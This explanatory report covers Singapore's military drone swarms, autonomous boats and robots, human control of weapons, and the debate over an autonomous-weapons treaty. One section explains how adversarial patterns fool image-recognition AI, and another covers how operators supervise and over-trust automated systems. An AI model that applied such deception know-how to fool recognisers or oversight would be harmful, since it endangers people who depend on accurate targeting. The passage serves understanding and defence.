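DSO has not published its method, so this example uses a common one, an auction among the drones. Three drones must cover two areas. Each drone bids its flight time in minutes, and the lowest bid wins.

| Drone | Time to area 1 | Time to area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 |

Each drone first bids for the area it can reach soonest. A and B bid for area 1, and C bids for area 2. When they exchange bids, A wins area 1 with 4 minutes to B's 5. B then switches to area 2 and wins it with 6 minutes to C's 7. C can't beat A's 4 minutes for area 1 either, so it waits. The two flights take 10 minutes in total, the lowest possible total here, and no drone or operator has to direct the others.

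If B then fails, C takes over area 2 and A carries on. Suppose B fails 3 minutes into its flight and C leaves immediately. C arrives at minute 10 instead of minute 6, so the failure delays arrival by 4 minutes.

Failures like this are routine in a large swarm. If each drone has a 2% chance of dropping out of a mission, a group of 50 will lose at least one about 64% of the time.

An auction doesn't always find the best way to divide areas among drones. Suppose drone A needs 4 minutes to reach area 1 and 5 to reach area 2, while drone B needs 5 and 12. A wins area 1 because it can get there sooner, which leaves B with the 12-minute flight, for a total of 16 minutes. Swapping the areas would reduce the total to 10. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) studies a well-known auction method that guarantees only that the result will score at least half as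 well as the best possible one.

### When messages go missing

In the three-drone example, suppose C never receives B's bid of 6. C still has its own bid of 7 recorded as the best offer for area 2, so B and C both fly there. The task gets done, but the swarm has used up its reserve. If a later message gets through, C turns back, having wasted some battery.

A drone that stops transmitting is harder to handle. B may have crashed or only flown behind a hill, and C cannot detect which. The designers have to choose how long C should wait before replacing B. If the wait is short, C will sometimes take off unnecessarily, but a longer wait leaves area 2 without a drone for longer when B has crashed.

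If the radio network splits in two, each half may assign all the work again among its own members. Sao and colleagues' proof that the drones will agree assumes that the network doesn't change and that every drone can reach every other, directly or through relays. Under those conditions, agreement takes at most as many rounds of messages as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of relay steps across the network. With two areas to assign and three drones in a line, A to B to C, that is at most four rounds.

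Sending more messages isn't a simple fix, because when many drones transmit at once, messages collide and some get lost. Sao and colleagues had each drone transmit only when its bids or its list of winners changed. They tested this in simulations with 5 to 50 drones, without flying any, and it cut message traffic by up to 52% while allocating tasks as well as before.

### The Wallaby swarm and LOCUST

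*SAF to develop “high-low” mix of capabilities* (Yong, 2026) reports that the SAF flew a coordinated swarm of over 50 drones on surveillance missions at Exercise Wallaby 2025, the first time it had used a swarm for surveillance at the exercise. Some press reports gave larger numbers. NextGen Defense reported over 100 autonomous systems flying for 560 hours, and Batam News Asia's *Future of Warfare* (2025) had "200-drone swarms" in its headline but over 50 coordinated drones in its text. The 200 probably comes from the more than 200 advanced systems of all kinds that the SAF deployed across 17 field trials, and from DSTA technology that lets one soldier control up to 200 drones. The official figure of over 50 is the safest to use for the swarm.

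That technology is LOCUST, short for Low-Cost Unmanned Sense-Strike Technology. DSTA says, without mentioning DSO, that its team adapted it from drone light shows, did its own research, and built commercial technology into Robotics C3, the agency's in-house control system.

In an ordinary light show, a central computer plans every drone's path beforehand and checks that no two drones will collide. Each drone then follows its own path, timed by a shared clock. The drones hardly need to communicate with each other, so a show can use a large number of them. But if one drops out, nothing fills the gap unless the planner arranged for that in advance.

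Planned routes are sensible for mapping because each drone photographs its own strip of ground, and the operator can send another one later if a strip is missing. At Exercise Wallaby, software called TACMAP stitched thousands of such images into a 3D map, covering an area 25 times larger in an hour than before, although DSTA doesn't give either area in square kilometres. Planned routes are much less useful for following a truck that keeps turning off the road.

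LOCUST's 200 drones and DSO's self-organising swarm may have little in common, though both are called swarms. The British defence think tank RUSI would call most current systems "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", and reserves "swarming" for groups that react to new situations on their own (*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*). DSO's 2019 test was probably far smaller than LOCUST, but by that standard it was closer to a true swarm. LOCUST may have moved some way beyond its light-show origins, since DSTA describes its surveillance missions as autonomous, but it hasn't explained how the drones divide the work.

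DSTA is the most likely author of the software for the 50-drone swarm, and the swarm probably ran on LOCUST, because DSTA describes both in its account of the systems its engineers tested. MINDEF credits DSTA with the "central role" in developing and integrating the new technologies at the exercise, in collaboration with DSO, a ministry directorate and foreign companies. DSO may have contributed to the swarm, but no source says it did. The air force also tested a swarm at Forging Sabre in 2023 that launched itself and searched an area for hidden targets, but Teo doesn't say who wrote its software.

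### What the demonstrations leave out

No public source gives a failure rate for Foxhound, Harrier, DSO's swarm or LOCUST, or says how many attempts came before a successful one. This makes a good demonstration hard to interpret. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a video can be made from a single success. Ten successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, but would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The trade press reported 560 flight hours, but nobody reported how many faults occurred in that time, so the hours can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

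DSO does discuss failures, to its credit, but only those it later overcame. The V15 crashed before entering service, and Harrier failed many times before it walked. DSTA was more open about its counter-drone system at Exercise Wallaby in October 2026. Its technology development director, Ho Cheeng Tse, told Wong (2026), in *SAF puts mobile anti-drone system and airborne 5G network to the test*, that soldiers had found situations in which the system didn't detect drones in time, and others in which terrain made drones hard to track. Since DSTA disclosed these problems in a system that protects troops, secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the lack of similar remarks about the swarms.

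Jamming is the most serious omission. Ho's system forces a drone down by jamming the signal between it and its pilot. A swarm like DSO's should cope better with losing contact with its operator because its drones make decisions on board, but they still depend on messages from each other, which a jammer can also block. Outdoor drones also commonly rely on satellite positioning, which is easy to jam. Foxhound can drive without it, but DSO hasn't said whether its swarm can fly without it.

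Such systems can be tested independently. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which rival teams sent robots through the same underground courses and scored points for finding objects and reporting their locations correctly. Several teams then published how their systems worked and what went wrong. DSO's mapping robots would suit a similar contest, and publishing their scores would reveal little about how the SAF plans to use them.

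The SAF already has what it needs for a jamming test. Its counter-drone units and the swarm both took part in Wallaby in 2025, and in 2026 the units jammed drones from moving pickups while an infantry battalion prepared to try out attack-capable drones and DSO again took part (Wong (2026), in *Drones, 5G battlefield comms take centre stage at SAF’s largest overseas drill*). The SAF may well have tested its jammers against its own swarm by now, but it hasn't published any result.

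## What people decide and what the machines decide

Jamming a drone's communications cuts it off from the person in charge of it. How much that matters depends on what that person decides. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve an action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The difference is clearest when the operator of an armed machine is distracted or out of contact. A gun with a human on the loop may still fire, but one with a human in the loop will not. One boat can use both arrangements for different functions, so it makes little sense to apply either label to the whole boat.

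### Who controls what

The MARSEC USV's two-person crew sits in an operating centre on shore. One of them sets the mission and plots the course, and Tham writes that the boat "takes it from there". The crew is therefore on the loop for steering. The team lead controls the warning sounds, the weapons and a laser dazzler, which temporarily disorients people with intense light. A person fires the boat's 12.7 mm gun by remote control, either for warning shots or for shots meant to hit. A MINDEF footnote also distinguishes autonomous navigation from remotely operated "operational systems".

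That is tighter control than approving a target the software has proposed. MINDEF lists the gun as "stabilised", which means that motors hold it steady while the boat rolls. Many remote weapons can also lock on to and follow a target the gunner has picked, but it is unclear from either account whether this one can. If it can, a person still chooses the target and fires, but a tracking error could swing the gun towards a neighbouring boat.

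In DSO's swarm, the operator gives a high-level command and the drones divide up the tasks. Pioneer describes the operator's role as "largely supervisory", which suggests a human on the loop. Pioneer doesn't say whether the operator sees the drones' plan before they leave or can overrule part of it. The field test involved surveillance, where sending the wrong drone wastes some battery. Pioneer doesn't mention weapons, but if the drones were armed, choosing which one to send would be part of an attack.

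DSO's ground robots, Foxhound and Harrier, plan their own routes through unknown places. Tham reports that Harrier navigates autonomously but doesn't say whether anyone watches its video, approves its entry into a room or can stop it. In the public descriptions, neither robot carries a weapon. In these accounts, DSO's engineers say little about human control beyond the remark about supervising the swarm, and they don't discuss the use of force.

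### Five seconds per drone

LOCUST, DSTA's control system, lets one soldier control up to 200 drones. If the soldier looks at each drone for five seconds, looking at all 200 takes more than 16 minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about 10 km.

Nobody can supervise 200 drones that way, so the software has to send a request when a drone needs help. If each drone sends one request every two hours on average, and each request takes 20 seconds to settle, the soldier gets a request every 36 seconds on average and is busy 56% of the time.

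Some requests will still arrive while the soldier is handling another. If they arrive at random, the average wait is *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *s* is the time per request and *ρ* is the share of time the soldier is busy. Here the average wait is 12.5 seconds. If conditions get worse and each drone sends a request every 75 minutes instead, the soldier is busy 89% of the time and the average wait rises to 80 seconds.

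In combat, many requests will come at once, because a jammer or a sudden storm would affect many drones together. If all 200 sent requests at the same time, the last would wait over an hour. The designers therefore have to decide what a drone does while it waits, and in a crisis that decision may matter more than anything the soldier does.

Two people operate each MARSEC USV, which is a large crew by comparison. But if one crew ran several boats and two of the boats met suspicious vessels at the same time, one team lead would be responsible for two guns.

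### Too much trust

Reliable software creates a different problem for the person watching it. The MARSEC USV ran for over 1,000 hours without needing anyone to intervene, so its operators had no real emergencies to practise on. People in that position tend to stop checking, a habit called automation bias. Training helps somewhat. The two operators Tham interviewed trained for about three months. The team lead's course covered driving a small craft and the rules of the road, so he should at least recognise a bad turn.

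Requiring a person to approve each target doesn't ensure that anyone will catch the software's mistakes. If the software picks the right target 99 times in 100, an operator who approves everything will also be right 99 times in 100, so an excellent record doesn't show whether the operator would notice a wrong target. The SAF could measure this by including known false targets in exercises and counting how many the operators approve.

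Governments have started to discuss the problem at the UN, where delegations called for measures against automation bias at a session on 2 September 2026 (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). Mexico's delegate also wanted tests that reflect how unpredictable real combat is. A test with an alert operator and one target at a time would miss most of the difficulties described above.

### Lost links

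If the MARSEC USV loses contact with shore, its navigation software can presumably keep avoiding ships, because the sensors are on the boat. The boat still needs a rule for whether to continue the patrol, return home or stop, and stopping in a shipping lane is dangerous. If every shot needs a command from shore, the gun should be unable to fire. That protects bystanders but leaves the boat unable to defend itself against boarders. Neither MINDEF nor Tham explains what the boat does when it loses contact.

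A slow link can also be a problem. A speedboat doing 40 knots travels about 10 metres in half a second, so if the video is delayed by half a second, the gunner is aiming at a place the boat has already left.

Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to remove the person, because a weapon that needs permission is useless when jamming blocks the signal. Having too many targets is another reason. Singapore's foreign minister told the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025 that in war "human fingers, even today, are often not on the triggers" (Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). He attributed this to the urgency of identifying and dealing with many targets at once.

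### Deceived sensors

An enemy can also fool the software without interfering with the link. Terence Neo, an AI scientist at DSO, told Tham in 2022 that a pattern added to a tank could hide it from image-recognition AI or make it look like "something harmless".

To see why this works, suppose a simplified recogniser multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is high enough. An enemy who knows the weights can slightly darken every pixel that counts towards "tank" and slightly brighten every pixel that counts against it. These changes all push the total the same way, whereas random noise mostly cancels out. If the weights are all the same size, the designed pattern moves the total about 1,000 times (the square root of a million) as far as random noise of equal strength. Real recognisers are more complicated but have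 a similar weakness. An enemy painting a real tank can't control every pixel, so the pattern has to be bolder.

DSO's team built models that resist such patterns, partly by cleaning up the image first. The simplest cleaning method is to average neighbouring pixels. This blurs out fine patterns, but it also blurs real detail, and a distant boat may be only a few pixels wide. An enemy who knows the cleaning method may be able to design a pattern that survives it.

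In Neo's demonstration, the AI correctly recognised a photograph of the actress Elizabeth Olsen despite the added noise. Tham gives no success rate and doesn't say whether any SAF vehicle uses the technique, so it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

The pattern is designed to fool software, so a person looking at the camera image would probably still see a tank. Human control is therefore a decent defence against this kind of deception, but only if the operator sees the image, not just the label "truck" on a map, and has time to look at it.

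### What Singapore has committed to

MINDEF set out four principles for military AI in 2021. At that stage it called them "preliminary", according to HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank. Singapore's 2025 submission to the UN gives them in full:

- Responsible: an AI system must have well-defined intended uses, and both its developers and its users are responsible for the outcomes.
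- Reliable: testing should match the intended use, and the design should minimise unintended bias and produce consistent output.
- Robust: designers should allow for cyber attacks and deception, and document development well enough to support explanations of how the system behaves.
- Safe: a system should be safe for its own platform and for the people and equipment around it.

DSO's work on deceptive patterns fits the third principle well, but none of the four principles requires a person to approve or even supervise the use of force. The first comes closest, but it covers who is accountable for an outcome, not who makes the decision.

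Ministers have gone further in speeches. In June 2026 the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, insisted that people must stay involved even as AI automates operations and speeds up decisions, according to Tamil Murasu (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper. In September the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", though he meant AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Either statement could allow for a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene but doesn't approve each action.

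At the Digital Defence Symposium on 21 July, the defence ministry warned that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right" (CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026)). The ministry probably meant that AI agents now take steps nobody specifically ordered, a risk the 2021 principles already cover as "emergent AI behaviour". Taken literally, the phrase is hard to reconcile with a principle that holds developers and users responsible.

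Parliament has learned less about human control. In *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing* (2025), dated 14 October, Chan said more SAF units would get unmanned systems and training. He didn't mention human control, but the question was about procurement, training and budgets.

In 2023 Singapore endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and a separate Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. It hosted talks among 15 countries in February 2024, then co-hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul that September, where it joined over 60 countries in endorsing a Blueprint for Action. Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, said the blueprint offered practical guidelines on safeguards, responsibility and compliance with international law. MINDEF's *Dr Ng: Singapore Endorses REAIM Blueprint for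 Action* (2024) reports that he also said it would help ensure "appropriate human decision making at crisis points". In February 2025 Southeast Asian defence ministers jointly promised to promote accountable and responsible use of AI.

None of these texts clearly binds DSO's designs. The REAIM documents and the Political Declaration are voluntary. Singapore says its own principles "have informed" how it develops, tests and deploys military AI, but names no inspector or penalty. MINDEF could write these principles into DSO's project requirements and quite likely does in some form, but Singapore doesn't say so in its submission. The firmest constraint is international humanitarian law, which affects DSO indirectly. It binds the SAF when it uses a weapon and, among other things, forbids attacks on civilians, so DSO has good reason not to design a weapon that soldiers can't use lawfully.

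### Singapore in the treaty talks

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Singapore became a full party in 2024, according to *Statement by Ariel Koh, Delegate to the 80th UN General Assembly* (Koh, 2025). The convention's expert group is working with a definition that covers weapons able to select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. By MINDEF's description, a person selects and engages the MARSEC USV's targets, so the vessel falls outside the definition even though it steers autonomously.

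In *Disarmament*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the expert group the most appropriate forum and hopes that states will agree on "the elements of an instrument". That wording closely follows the group's mandate, which leaves the nature of the instrument open, so it could be a treaty or a voluntary code.

Singapore has been cautious about negotiating an international instrument on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement calling for such negotiations. Singapore instead backed a statement with Australia, Britain, Canada and others that considered next steps but did not call for negotiations (RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the Killer Robots Debate*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute).

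### A treaty or national rules?

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its main concern is that users don't know exactly whom or what these weapons will strike, or when and where. It wants to ban those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale.

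Campaigners want similar rules. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, calls a treaty the only effective way to start. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it. The principle that developers and users are responsible is weak on this point because it doesn't guarantee that any of them could have prevented the outcome.

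The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such judgement and control. It also wants the group to restore a deleted passage saying that a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable and traceable.

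The best argument for national rules and testing is that, although a treaty can require human control, only tests can show whether an operator notices a wrong target or a boat behaves safely after losing its link. DSTA is developing methods for such tests with industry and universities, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. National rules are also easier to revise as the technology changes.

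A treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell from examining a gun whether it needs a human command to fire, because that depends on software, which engineers can change overnight. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists definitions among the main disagreements. A broad definition could cover guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

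Supporters of a treaty can answer much of this. A treaty could require testing and make an exception for missile defence, and traceable weapons would keep logs for investigators to examine. But testing can't settle whether a machine should be allowed to choose a human target. A ministry that writes its own rules can also relax them when a rival gains ground. Ng acknowledged that pressure when he said in Seoul that "all countries will want to maximise the application of AI".

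The harder objection to a treaty is that the most important countries may not join. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Peru's ambassador had already proposed negotiating a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the convention's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The convention's 128 parties will continue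 talks until 2028.

Willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines. It wouldn't bind Russia or the United States, but it might make autonomous attacks on people harder for any government to justify. Whether to join would be an awkward choice for Singapore. It called international law critical to the survival of small states in its submission, but by joining it would give up options that larger powers keep.

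A treaty like the current draft would probably leave the MARSEC USV as it is, but it would matter much more for an armed swarm. If one soldier had to approve strikes by 200 drones, spending five seconds on each would take over 16 minutes, and five seconds is very little time to decide whether to kill someone. The SAF would have to use fewer drones, assign more people, or let the software choose targets, which a treaty could prohibit.
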